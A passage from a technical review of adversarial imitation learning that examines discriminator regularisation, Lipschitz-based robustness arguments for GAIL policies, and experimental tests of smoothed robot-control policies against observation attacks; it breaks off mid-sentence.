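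Spectral normalisation performed best overall, with gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay equal to one another and only slightly behind. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, well-tuned agents performed excellently without any regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on the humanoid and hand tasks. It also mattered more with human demonstrations than with artificial ones, and Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because a discriminator can more easily detect the quirks of human behaviour.

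The useful amounts of regularisation were large. The best dropout setting switched off half the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies share four tasks on which one found the penalty indispensable and the other found it optional. Their set-ups differed in several ways:

| Setting | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
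| Tuning | One base configuration, with selected changes | About 25,000 random combinations per task in the main experiment |
| Policy learning | An extension of DDPG | SAC, TD3 or D4PG |
| Discriminator's learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.000001 to 0.0003 |
| Replay buffer | 100,000 steps for each of 16 workers | 300,000 to 3 million steps |
| Gradient penalty applies to | D | The logit |
| Length of training | Fixed time | Fixed number of steps |

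The learning rate is the most likely explanation. Orsini and colleagues found that an unregularised discriminator worked best at a rate of 0.000001, the lowest in their main experiment. Blondé and colleagues used a rate 500 times higher, above any in that experiment. Adam, the optimiser in both studies, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. A thousand updates can therefore move a weight by about 0.5 at the higher rate but only 0.001 at the lower one. A discriminator that changes so slowly is unlikely to form sharp peaks before the policy changes, and Orsini and colleagues suggest that a very low rate itself acts as a regulariser.

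Most of the other regularisers made performance much less sensitive to the learning rate. This matters because Orsini and colleagues chose their settings using the true return, which people who need imitation learning usually don't have. A gradient penalty may therefore be worth having when nobody can tune the agent, even if a perfectly tuned agent would not need one.

The learning rate does not easily explain why spectral normalisation was the best method in one study and failed in the other, since Orsini and colleagues found it fairly insensitive to the rate. Nor does the slope limit. The discriminator computes a number h, the logit, and squashes it into a probability D, so that:

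‖∇D‖ = D(1−D) · ‖∇h‖

The slope of D is the slope of h multiplied by D(1−D), which is never more than 0.25. Spectral normalisation limits the slope of h to 1, so it limits the slope of D to 0.25. This is stricter than the slope of 1 that Blondé and colleagues targeted with their penalty. If an upper limit were all that mattered, spectral normalisation should have worked for them too. The limit may have been too tight for their set-up, or the policy algorithm may explain the difference, but no experiment in either study separates these possibilities.

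Orsini and colleagues were responding to the 2020 version of Blondé and colleagues' paper. In the 2022 version, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also limit the discriminator's slope indirectly. Dropout at rate r, for example, multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1−r. On this reading, the studies agree that the slope must be limited and differ only on how to limit it. But almost any form of regularisation tends to make a network smoother, and Orsini and colleagues did not measure slopes, so their results cannot show that these methods worked because of smoothness.

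Neither study tested robustness to perturbation. Both measured the policies' return with accurate observations and the same dynamics as in training. The results therefore concern how reliably a policy learns, not how it behaves when a sensor is wrong. Limiting the slope of D also does not directly limit how sharply the policy's actions change with its observations.

### Later ways to stabilise training

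Chirra and colleagues observe that most work on stability has concentrated on improving the discriminator. Some of this work does not limit the discriminator's slope. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) analyse training as a system that changes continuously over time. They find that, with an entropy bonus, training cannot settle at the point where the policy matches the expert and D is one half everywhere, because the bonus keeps pushing the policy towards more random behaviour.

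They designed corrections for both networks and proved that, in a simplified one-step setting, training that starts near the expert's behaviour converges to it. The policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the learner is trying to find. The practical method therefore corrects only the discriminator, by subtracting a penalty from the objective that it maximises:

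(w/2) · (D − ½)²

This version weakens the reward signal. In the earlier example, where the learner's occupancy is (5, 5) and the expert's is (8, 2), action A normally earns 0.62 more than B. The gap falls to 0.51 with w = 1 and to 0.19 with w = 10. A still earns more, but the policy is less likely to overshoot. This version has no convergence guarantee and does not remove the effect of the entropy bonus.

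Luo and colleagues added the penalty to the replay-based method of Kostrikov and colleagues, which already uses a gradient penalty. Training converged five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and the swings in return on Ant shrank by a factor of about ten, so the gradient penalty alone evidently doesn't remove all the oscillation. When Luo and colleagues added the same penalty to the original GAIL, the average return on Ant rose from 2,087 to 2,411, level with the expert, but the gains on four other tasks were below 5%.

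Another approach changes what the discriminator has to learn. A diffusion model receives data mixed with random noise and predicts the noise, and its error is small for data like those it trained on. *DiffAIL* (2023) builds this error into the discriminator so that it generalises better beyond the recorded pairs. *SD2AIL* (2025) gives a formula of this kind. With D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, it becomes:

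1 − D(s,a) = average over noise levels of exp(−error)

An error of 0.1 at every noise level gives a reward of 2.35, and an error of 1 gives 0.46. Another version, DRAIL, compares the diffusion model's error when conditioned on the expert label with its error when conditioned on the learner label. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), which uses DRAIL to train robots, describes it as less prone to overfitting than an ordinary discriminator. A comparison in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) suggests a possible reason, which is that a diffusion model has to predict a whole pattern of noise, whereas an ordinary discriminator outputs only one number. Like an ordinary discriminator, the model has to keep training so that the policy cannot exploit it.

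*PDM* changes the discriminator's data instead. It first trains a policy to track the reference motions in the simulator, then uses that policy's slightly random behaviour as the expert data. The expert's and learner's data then come from the same robot model and physics, which removes many of the differences that let the discriminator tell them apart. Making the reference motions physically feasible only slightly reduced the gap between the discriminator's scores for the expert and the learner. With the added randomness, the discriminator used all its input features, but too much randomness made the robot track the motions less accurately.

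Work on language models uses similar measures. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator with an automatic check for correct answers. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, and it receives only those model answers that pass the check, so it cannot succeed just by spotting mistakes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the size of the rewards and updates the discriminator several times per policy update, on the grounds that an undertrained discriminator produces noisy rewards. Orsini and colleagues, by contrast, found that a very slow discriminator worked best without a regulariser. A discriminator can evidently learn too slowly as well as too fast, and the right pace depends on the task and the algorithm.

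Smoothing also has a drawback when the correct reward changes abruptly. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains simulated road users, for whom a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision. Gradient penalties modestly improved an older GAIL method for traffic. When they were added to the paper's own method, they made the cars' motion slightly more realistic but lowered realism overall, because the discriminator became worse at detecting collisions and cars leaving the road.

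Stable training does not guarantee good behaviour either. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, GAIL trained without numerical trouble. The discriminator's accuracy settled at 55–60%, close to the 50% that theory predicts for a perfect imitator, yet the policy played badly. Tests showed that the discriminator's score depended strongly on how close the player's peg was to the ball. Good players tend to stay near the ball, but a policy can learn to do this without learning to play.

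## Does a smooth discriminator make the policy robust?

A discriminator is smooth if it has a small Lipschitz constant, which limits its slope. This can make training more reliable, and Memarian and colleagues argue that it also makes the finished policy less sensitive to errors in its observations. The agent no longer uses the discriminator after training, so any such benefit must come from what the policy learned from it. In their argument, the effect passes from the discriminator to the reward, then to the Q-function, the policy and finally the return.

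| Claim | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| A smooth discriminator gives a smooth reward | True unless D gets close to zero |
| A smooth reward gives a smooth optimal Q-function | Proved, but only under a strong condition on the dynamics |
| A smooth Q-function gives a smooth policy | False without further assumptions |
| A smooth policy keeps most of its return when observations are wrong | Proved, but the guarantee is often too weak to be useful |

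### From the discriminator to the reward

Memarian and colleagues treat the discriminator as the reward, but GAIL's reward is −log D, and taking the logarithm changes the slope:

slope of −log D = (slope of D) / D

Suppose D changes by at most 1 per metre. Where D is 0.5, moving the car 5 centimetres can raise D to 0.55, which lowers the reward from 0.69 to 0.60. Where D is 0.05, the same move can raise D to 0.10, which lowers the reward from 3.00 to 2.30. The reward is 20 times as steep as D at D = 0.05, and its slope has no upper bound as D approaches zero.

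Blondé and colleagues argue that such low values rarely matter in practice, because on the learner's own behaviour D starts near 1 and settles at one half, where the reward is only twice as steep as D. This is reasonable on average but not for every pair. D falls below one half on pairs that the learner produces less often than the expert, and the reward is supposed to attract the learner to those pairs.

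Blondé and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why log(1−D) did badly as a reward in their experiments. Its slope is the slope of D divided by 1−D, so it is steepest early in training, when D is close to 1. At D = 0.99 it is 100 times as steep as D. On most of their tasks, a bias towards short runs could also explain the result, but they still found this reward considerably worse on HalfCheetah, where falling over does not end a run. But Orsini and colleagues found log(1−D) nearly as good as the best reward for imitating trained policies, so a steep reward does not always do harm.

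Constraining the logit h instead of D solves the problem. The slope of −log D is the slope of h multiplied by 1−D, and 1−D is never more than 1. Spectral normalisation limits the slope of h to 1, so it also limits the slope of the reward to 1. A gradient penalty cannot guarantee this because it is applied only at sampled points.

### From the reward to the Q-function

The main theorem of Memarian and colleagues concerns a fixed reward r(s) that depends only on the state and has a slope of at most L. It limits how steeply the optimal Q-function, Q*, can change with the state. Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. With N state variables, the bound is:

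‖∇Q*(s,a)‖ ≤ √N · L · Σ (γC)ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The constant C describes how quickly the effect of a small change in the state can grow. For every state variable and every later reward, the theorem requires that:

effect of changing the variable now ≤ C · average effect of changing the same variable one step later

With a single state variable and no randomness, this holds if two optimally driven cars that start 1 centimetre apart are at most C centimetres apart after one step. Moving a car by a small distance then changes the current reward by at most L times that distance, the next reward by at most CL times that distance, the one after by at most C²L times, and so on. Discounting and adding these effects gives the sum in the bound, which equals 1/(1−γC) if γC is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. The factor √N appears because the proof allows the slope in each variable to be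 as large as L.

The table gives the bound for N = 17, as on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with L = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| C | Bound on the slope of Q* |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 38 |
| 1 | 412 |
| 1.01 | 41,000 |
| 1.02 | Infinite |

The guarantee therefore no longer holds if small differences can grow by slightly more than 1% per step. Walking robots are unlikely to stay within that limit in every state, because a small difference in foot position can decide whether the foot touches the ground.

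The requirement can also fail when the dynamics are gentle, because it compares each variable only with itself. Suppose the car's state is its position and sideways speed, and the reward depends only on position. Changing the speed now changes the next position and therefore the next reward, but changing the speed one step later does not affect that reward. The requirement is then that a positive number be at most C times zero, which is impossible for any C. Q* may still be smooth, but the theorem does not show it. A trained discriminator would probably respond to speed as well, so some C might exist, but it could be very large.

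The proof also has a smaller gap, because the condition describes an agent that acts optimally from the current step, whereas Q*(s,a) allows any first action. A similar condition on the first step, with the action held fixed, would close the gap.

More seriously, the condition depends on the optimal policy. If that policy steers left on one side of a point and right on the other, two cars that start 1 centimetre apart can end up much further apart after one step. Assuming that C is small therefore partly assumes that the policy is smooth, which is what the argument is meant to establish.

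Other proofs avoid this circularity. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that Q* is Lipschitz for tasks with a fixed number of steps if the reward and the dynamics are Lipschitz in the state and action, whatever the policy does. The proof works because the maximum of several functions with slopes of at most L also has a slope of at most L. With n steps left, and with λ_r and λ_p as the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the dynamics, the slope of Q* is at most:

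λ_r · (1 + λ_p + λ_p² + … + λ_pⁿ⁻¹)

This is always finite but can be very large. With λ_r = 1 and λ_p = 1.02, it is 312 for 100 steps and about 20 billion for 1,000. For discounted tasks that never end, *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves under regularity conditions that the slope of Q* is at most λ_r/(1−γλ_p) if γλ_p is below 1.

The conditions behind these results can fail for a pole balanced on a cart. The more the pole leans, the further it tends to fall, so the dynamics alone amplify small differences, even though a good policy corrects them. The condition of Memarian and colleagues applies to the system with the policy in control, so it could still hold for the pole.

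### When a smooth reward gives a steep Q-function

The slope of the Q-function can be infinite, so an infinite bound is not always the result of a weak proof. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) gives an example with one state variable between −1 and 1 and one available action. The state is multiplied by 1.15 at every step until it reaches either end of the range, and the reward equals the state. With γ = 0.75, the slope of the Q-function at zero is 1/(1 − 0.75 × 1.15), or about 7.3. With γ = 0.9, the product 0.9 × 1.15 exceeds 1 and the slope at zero is infinite. The reward has a slope of 1 in both cases, so a smooth reward is not enough to keep the slope of the Q-function finite.

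Even then, the Q-function is continuous. Maran and colleagues prove that it is Hölder continuous whenever the reward, dynamics and policy are Lipschitz and the ranges of states and actions are bounded. Two states a distance d apart then differ in value by at most a constant times d^β, for some exponent β between 0 and 1, where β = 1 is Lipschitz continuity. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the exponent for dynamics that stretch differences by a factor of up to L per step. β is 1 if L is below 1/γ, and ln(1/γ)/ln L if L is above it. With L = 1.02 and γ = 0.99, where the bound of Memarian and colleagues is infinite, β is about 0.51. Making a sensor error 100 times smaller then tightens the bound on the change in value by a factor of only about 10.

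Occasional stretching may also be harmless. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) states that the value function is Lipschitz at a state if the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, is below −log γ. With γ = 0.99, the distance between trajectories can grow by about 1% per step on average, even if it grows by more on some steps.

### Compounding variations

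Blondé and colleagues study the Q-function of whatever policy the agent currently follows, which is more relevant to training than the optimal one. They also let the reward depend on the action, as GAIL's does. Their theorem assumes that the dynamics and the policy are deterministic. If the slopes of the reward, dynamics and policy are at most δ, A and B, it says that the slope of Q is at most:

δ / √(1 − γ²C), where C = A² · max(1, B²) and γ²C is below 1

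They call this effect "compounding variations", by analogy with compounding errors. A small change in the state changes the next action and the next state, and those changes carry into later steps. Steep dynamics or a steep policy can therefore make the Q-function much steeper than the reward. In a fixed-length task, the effect is worst at the start, when the most steps remain.

The effect is real, but the formula is wrong. The proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares, which can be much smaller. Suppose the state never changes, the reward equals the state and the policy always takes the same action. With γ = 0.99, Q is 100 times the state plus nothing else, so its slope is 100, but the formula allows at most 7.1. A similar mistake earlier in the proof affects C. Correcting both gives:

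δ / (1 − γA√(1+B²)), if γA√(1+B²) is below 1

For the unchanging state this gives exactly 100.

The corrected bound is finite only if the slopes are small, which is a hard condition to meet. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the policy's slope B would have to be below about 0.14. Blondé and colleagues also measure A with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix of slopes. For a robot with 17 readings that barely change from one step to the next, A is already about √17, or 4.1, so the bound is infinite. A norm that measures only the greatest stretch in any one direction would avoid this particular problem.

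Maran and colleagues use an older condition of the same kind, γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_p and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. They call it "very demanding and often unrealistic". With γ = 0.99 and L_p = 1, L_π would have to be below about 0.01, so the policy could barely respond to the state.

Both results assume a smooth policy and conclude that its Q-function is smooth. The argument for robustness needs the reverse.

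### From the Q-function to the policy

Memarian and colleagues say that a Lipschitz Q-function leads to a Lipschitz policy, but their theorem stops at the Q-function. For a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q, the claim is false. Suppose there are two actions with:

Q(s, a₁) = s and Q(s, a₂) = −s

Both functions have a slope of 1. The greedy policy chooses a₁ when s is positive and a₂ when s is negative, so an arbitrarily small sensor error near zero can reverse its choice.

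A smooth Q-function does limit the cost of such mistakes. If s is 0.01 and the sensor reads −0.01, the policy takes the wrong action, but its Q is only 0.02 lower. In general, suppose Q* changes by at most L_Q per unit of state and the sensor error is at most ε. The action that looks best can then be worse than the truly best one by at most 2L_Qε, since the error can make the best action look worse by L_Qε and another look better by the same amount. Added up over a whole run with discounting, the loss is at most:

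2L_Qε / (1−γ)

So an abrupt policy can still be robust, and a smooth Q-function can help without making the policy smooth. But the guarantee is weak. With L_Q = 38 and γ = 0.99, it limits the loss to about 7,600ε. A perfect imitator's total surrogate reward is only about 69, so the guarantee gives no useful limit for sensor errors above about 0.009. It also applies to the loss in the discriminator's reward, which may differ from the loss in the task itself.

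Randomness makes the policy smoother. A softmax policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), and a higher temperature α makes the choice more random. In the two-action example, the probability of a₁ changes fastest at s = 0, where its slope is 1/(2α), or 5 at α = 0.1. If Q changes by at most L_Q per unit of state, the total variation distance between the action probabilities changes by at most L_Q/(2α) per unit. With L_Q = 38 and α = 0.1, this limit is 190.

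GAIL's entropy bonus has a similar effect, and its weight λ corresponds to α. On Reacher, Ho and Ermon used λ = 0.001, which would allow a slope of 500 in the two-action example. On their other tasks λ was zero, so the bonus provided no smoothing. With an entropy bonus, Q also has to include future entropy bonuses, which the Q* in the theorem does not.

With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a smooth Q-function can have two peaks, one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing on the right. A small change in the state can make the other peak higher, so the best action jumps. Even if Q has only one peak, the best action can change sharply with the state when that peak is nearly flat. Ruling this out requires a minimum curvature around the peak and a limit on how fast Q's slope with respect to the action changes with the state, and a small Lipschitz constant for Q guarantees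 neither.

The problem is clearest when training ends with D equal to one half everywhere, so that the discriminator is as smooth as possible. The reward is 0.69 at every step and Q is constant, so every policy is optimal, including the earlier learner whose steering has a steep stretch. That learner drives exactly like the expert until it receives a false reading.

The policies that Memarian and colleagues trained are neural networks that output the mean and spread of a normal distribution over actions. These outputs change continuously with the state, but they can change very steeply. How steeply depends on the reward, the network's starting weights, the training algorithm and the states the policy visits. A smooth reward might still lead training towards a smoother network, but the theorem does not cover this.

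### From the policy to the return

If the policy itself is smooth, the bound of Zhang and colleagues limits the lost return to a constant, here called K, times the largest total variation distance that a false observation can cause. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, combine this with a limit on the slope of the policy network. For a policy whose average action changes by at most L per unit of observation, with a fixed random spread of σ, their bound gives:

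largest loss in value ≤ K · Lε / (σ√(2π))

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, as before, the bound is about 7,900 Lε/σ. The loss cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when Lε is below about 1.3% of σ. For a car that corrects its steering by 4 degrees per metre, with a spread of 1 degree, the sensor error must be at most 3 millimetres for the bound to be informative.

The slope L is also hard to calculate for a neural network. Pedley and colleagues bound it by multiplying together simple limits on how much each layer can stretch its input. For example, a 64-by-64 weight matrix whose entries are all 1/8 or −1/8 can rotate its input without stretching it. Its true stretch is then 1, but the limit is 8, so with two such layers the bound overstates the slope by a factor of 64. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

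Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, provably never makes this bound worse. But the policy itself can still become more sensitive, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that the policy is smoother. If two parts of a network respond to a reading in equal and opposite ways, their effects cancel and the output doesn't change. Removing one part makes the output respond to the reading, even though the bound goes down.

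Total variation distance is a poor measure for continuous actions. It is 1 for any two different deterministic actions, so it treats a difference of 0.1 degrees in steering like one of 90 degrees. Maran and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which for deterministic actions is just the distance between them. They derived their bound to compare an imitator with an expert, but the same argument works for a policy with and without false observations. If L_Q now limits how fast the policy's Q-function changes with the action, and L_π how fast the action changes with the observation, then:

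loss in return ≤ L_Q · L_π · ε / (1−γ)

Suppose one degree of steering changes Q by at most 0.5, the policy corrects by 4 degrees per metre, and the sensor error is at most 0.1 metres. The action is then wrong by at most 0.4 degrees. With γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, out of a possible 100. If the policy's actions had a spread of 1 degree, the bound based on total variation would be about 3,200.

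This bound uses both a smooth policy and a smooth Q-function, so it comes closest to what the argument needs. However, Memarian and colleagues' theorem limits how Q* changes with the state, not how the policy's own Q changes with the action. Maran and colleagues prove that a smooth environment and a smooth policy are not enough by themselves. For some such combinations, a small change in the policy's actions can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large multiple of that change. If Q is only Hölder continuous, with an exponent of 0.51, halving the bound on the loss requires actions almost four times as accurate.

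Adding random noise to the actions can compensate for steep dynamics, because it averages Q over nearby actions. Maran and colleagues prove that with noise of spread σ, the lost return is at most proportional to the difference in actions divided by σ, without assuming that the environment is smooth. The guarantee compares two noisy policies, so it is useful only if noise does not ruin the expert's performance. They added noise to nine experts, trained with three algorithms on a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. In at least seven cases, performance did not drop significantly even when σ was close to half the allowed action range.

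Experiments with ordinary reinforcement learning suggest that smoothing the policy directly can protect it far better than these bounds guarantee. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, altered the observations of simulated robot arms to make them do the opposite of what they had learned. The best attack on an arm trained to open a window scored 4,505 points for closing it. The score stayed above 4,000 after adversarial training but fell to 485 when training penalised changes in the policy's actions.

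Such smoothing can reduce performance on the original task, because a policy sometimes needs to react sharply. Yamabe and colleagues therefore weakened the penalty for later steps in each run. When there was no attack, this version scored higher than uniform smoothing on all ten tasks, by an average of 28.2%. It gave similar protection on most tasks, but not all. When the attacker's goal was to close a drawer, the attack scored 4 points against uniform smoothing and 4,860 against the weakened version, about as many as with no defence.

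### The effect of a moving reward

The theorem of Memarian and colleagues assumes a fixed reward and an agent that acts optimally for it. GAIL meets neither assumption, because its reward keeps changing and its policy takes only a short step towards the optimum for each version. The steps must be short because a policy that was optimal for the current reward could overshoot the expert.

Smooth discriminators could still plausibly affect the policy's robustness. If every discriminator gives a reward with slope at most L, the average of those rewards also has slope at most L. The theorem could apply if training against the whole sequence of discriminators amounted to optimising that average, but nobody has proved this for GAIL. Even then, a smooth Q-function would not guarantee a smooth policy.

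The proofs therefore support separate parts of the argument under different assumptions, and they do not combine into a guarantee for GAIL. The claim that smoothing the discriminator makes the policy more robust rests on experiments. Memarian and colleagues tested it by measuring how strongly trained policies react to small changes in their observations and how much return they lose when those observations are noisy.

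## Training for local smoothness and what the tests show

Memarian and colleagues add a penalty to GAIL's training that discourages sharp changes in the output of either the discriminator or the policy. They describe the method and its tests in *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021), a retitled version of their earlier paper. The policy penalty directly limits how much a false reading can change the agent's actions. The discriminator penalty helps only if a smoother discriminator produces a smoother policy, which the theory does not guarantee.

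### Penalising the worst nearby change

For each sampled input, the method looks for the input within a radius r at which the network's output differs most. Training then penalises that difference:

discriminator penalty: E[ max |D(x) − D(x̂)| ], over x̂ within r of x

policy penalty: E[ max Jeff( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ) ], over ŝ within r of s

Jeff is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, it equals (Δ/σ)². With σ = 0.2, the divergence is 0.25 if the means are 0.1 apart and 1 if they are 0.2 apart. A policy can also reduce this penalty by acting more randomly, without becoming smoother. Raising σ to 0.4 reduces the divergence for means 0.1 apart from 0.25 to about 0.06.

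Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so Memarian and colleagues approximate it with ten gradient steps. They then update the network on its usual loss plus the penalty.

A gradient penalty, by contrast, measures the slope at a single point. The policy that steers 4 degrees per metre up to one metre from the centre and 200 degrees per metre just beyond has a slope of only 4 at 0.95 metres, so a gradient penalty there does not detect the steep section. A search within 0.1 metres of that point can reach a reading of 1.05, where the steering is 14 degrees instead of 3.8. But if its first step goes towards the centre, the search misses the steep section and ends at 0.85 metres, where the steering differs by only 0.4 degrees.

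The penalty also covers only states near the sampled ones. If the learner stays within half a metre of the centre and r is 0.1, the penalty never applies to the steep stretch, so a false reading of 1.1 metres will still make the car swerve.

### Tests on three robots

Memarian and colleagues tested the method on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They compared it with plain GAIL and with GAIL trained on noisy observations, then added Gaussian noise to the trained policies' observations. They report that their policies did significantly better under noise than plain GAIL, and that smoothing the discriminator alone made the policy smoother. The discriminator penalty brought no gain in one comparison, apparently on HalfCheetah. They present the returns as graphs without exact numbers.

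The discriminator penalty could also improve scores under noise by stabilising training, which could produce a better policy overall without making it less sensitive to noise. Measuring how much the policy's output changes with its observations helps to distinguish this effect from that of smoothness.

These tests do not establish robustness to attack. Training uses approximately worst-case perturbations, but the tests use random noise, and random errors largely cancel out. The sensitivity measure has a similar limitation because it averages over directions. HalfCheetah's policy turns 17 readings into six motor commands. Suppose one policy's commands shift by 0.41 per unit of sensor error in each of six independent directions, while another's shift by 1 in a single direction, and neither policy responds to error in any other direction. The root-mean-square shift over all directions is 0.24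 for both, but the worst error of a given size moves the second policy's commands 2.4 times as far as the first's.

### A limit on the whole network

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, limit a cloned policy's slope everywhere, including far from the recorded states. They measure each layer's weight matrix by its largest row sum of absolute weights, which bounds how much the layer can stretch its input. They rescale the matrix so that this bound equals a learned number kᵢ. The product of these numbers bounds the slope of the whole network, and training penalises it only when it exceeds a chosen limit L:

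λ · max( k₁ · k₂ · … · k_M − L, 0 )

The penalty disappears below L, so it doesn't push the policy to become as smooth as possible. Anyone can calculate the product after training without searching for bad inputs.

Wu and colleagues use the policy's Lipschitz constant L_π to derive a certificate, a proven limit on the return that an attack can take away:

largest loss in value ≤ α · L_π · ε

For a policy that chooses randomly among a fixed set of actions, α is the largest reward divided by (1−γ)². In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step, so α is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. With the network limit of 10 that the paper uses for CartPole, its formula gives L_π = 20. At ε = 0.1, the certificate therefore allows a loss of 20,000, even though the discounted return cannot exceed 100.

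For deterministic policies, α depends on how quickly the reward and the dynamics change with the state and action. Wu and colleagues measure change in the dynamics by the total variation distance between next-state distributions. The other three tasks in their experiments are simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, so if two actions lead to even slightly different next states, the distance between the next-state distributions is 1, however close the actions are. No finite constant can satisfy the condition, so the certificate does not apply.

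The experiments are more encouraging than the certificate. Wu and colleagues trained clones on 100 recorded runs per task and compared their method with SR²L. SR²L penalises the largest change in the policy's action between nearby states, much like the policy penalty in locally Lipschitz GAIL. One attack used a network trained to change the policy's actions as much as possible, and the other estimated which actions lead to low returns. Each cell gives the average return with no perturbation, with random noise and with the stronger attack.

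| Task | Size limit | Plain cloning | Global limit | SR²L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 3,340 / 2,087 / 889 | 3,330 / 2,647 / 1,094 | 3,182 / 1,507 / 873 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 4,378 / 4,370 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 4,368 / 2,268 | 4,418 / 4,347 / 1,379 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5,399 / 5,244 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 5,313 / 3,548 | 5,449 / 5,380 / 2,430 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 483 / 480 / 186 | 473 / 474 / 207 | 440 / 400 / 177 |

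On Walker2d, random noise lowered the plain clone's return by 8 points, while the attack lowered it by almost 3,000. A noise test alone would have shown no difference between the plain clone and the smoother one, even though the smoother one kept 63% more of its return under attack. The global limit reduced return only slightly without noise, but Hopper still kept only a third of its normal return when perturbed. Results vary greatly between runs, with standard deviations above 1,500 for both clones on Walker2d under attack.

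SR²L stayed within 5% of plain cloning under attack on every task. This is a reason for caution about locally Lipschitz GAIL, but not a direct test of it. Wu and colleagues adapted SR²L themselves, and a better-tuned version might do better. Cloning also applies the penalty only near the expert's states, whereas GAIL can apply it near the states the learner reaches.

Local penalties have produced better results in other settings. Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Regularized Policy Learning Guided by Trajectory Optimization*, clone motions that a planner calculates and penalise the squared change in action under the worst nearby perturbation. They found that the penalty made policies more robust to sensor noise and to differences between the planner's model and the robot. They also warn that the search for the worst perturbation can produce perturbations so strong that they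 harm learning. One version of their method therefore accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the policy's weights, which takes more computation because it requires differentiating through every step of the search.

### Attacks that plan ahead

A local penalty limits the error at each step, but small errors can add up over a run. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an attacker to make a simulated car crash during a left turn across oncoming traffic. The attacker is rewarded only for a collision, so it learns to set one up over several steps. At each step it chooses a target acceleration for the car, then takes 50 gradient steps to find a small change in the observations that brings the car's acceleration close to that target.

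One of the policies that Fan and colleagues attacked was trained with TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with deterministic policies. Its acceleration changed less near five sampled observations than that of any other baseline. Yet its success rate fell from 74% without an attack to 5% when the attacker could change each input by up to 0.05. They conclude that local smoothness does not guarantee robustness.

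Their evidence for this is limited. They did not train the TD3 policy to be smooth, and five observations are too few to show that it was smooth throughout a run. The policy also failed a quarter of the time even without an attack. But the mechanism is plausible. If an attacker makes the car accelerate slightly too much at every step, the car can enter the junction at the wrong moment even though the policy never reacts sharply.

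*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* offers stronger evidence because it tests policies trained to be smooth, using the same three robots as Memarian and colleagues. The policies were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the largest change in their action probabilities between nearby inputs. Each policy faced 2,328 learned attackers, counting different training settings and random seeds. The table compares these policies with Advis, the paper's own method, which estimates the worst-case return of whole runs from ordinary training data and trains the policy to keep that return high. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return against the most damaging attacker.

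| Robot | Size limit | Smoothness penalty | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,781 / 4,111 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,600 / 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

The smooth policy kept 77% of its return on HalfCheetah but only 7% on Walker2d. Advis did better against the strongest attacks, but its normal return was lower on all three robots.

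The Walker2d result also depends on a few very effective attackers. When scores were averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers, the smooth policy did better than Advis. An evaluation with few attackers could easily miss the failure, because a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of the worst 2%. Averaging over all attackers can also be misleading. In one comparison of five agents, the mean and the median both favoured an agent that some attacks reduced to almost no return.

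Training an attacker usually requires a reward for it to reduce, but Yamabe and colleagues used adversarial imitation to train an attacker from demonstrations instead. The attacker acts by showing the victim false observations. A discriminator compares the victim's resulting behaviour with demonstrations of what the attacker wants, and its score is the attacker's reward. Twenty demonstrations were enough, and four worked nearly as well.

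On the arm trained to open a window, the imitation-based attacker scored 3,962 points for making the arm close it. Random noise within the same limits scored 947. An attack that chose the best perturbation separately at each step scored 1,666, even though, unlike the imitation-based attacker, it had access to the victim's network. The same procedure could test a GAIL policy, since the attacker needs only demonstrations of some harmful behaviour, such as falling over.

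### Smoothing the early steps

Yamabe and colleagues weakened their smoothness penalty over each run because of a bound in which sensitivity at early steps matters more, since an early mistake affects everything that follows. Let G be the extra return that an attacker gains under its own reward, whose size is at most R. Let KL_t be the average KL divergence at step t between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack. The bound, with one correction, is:

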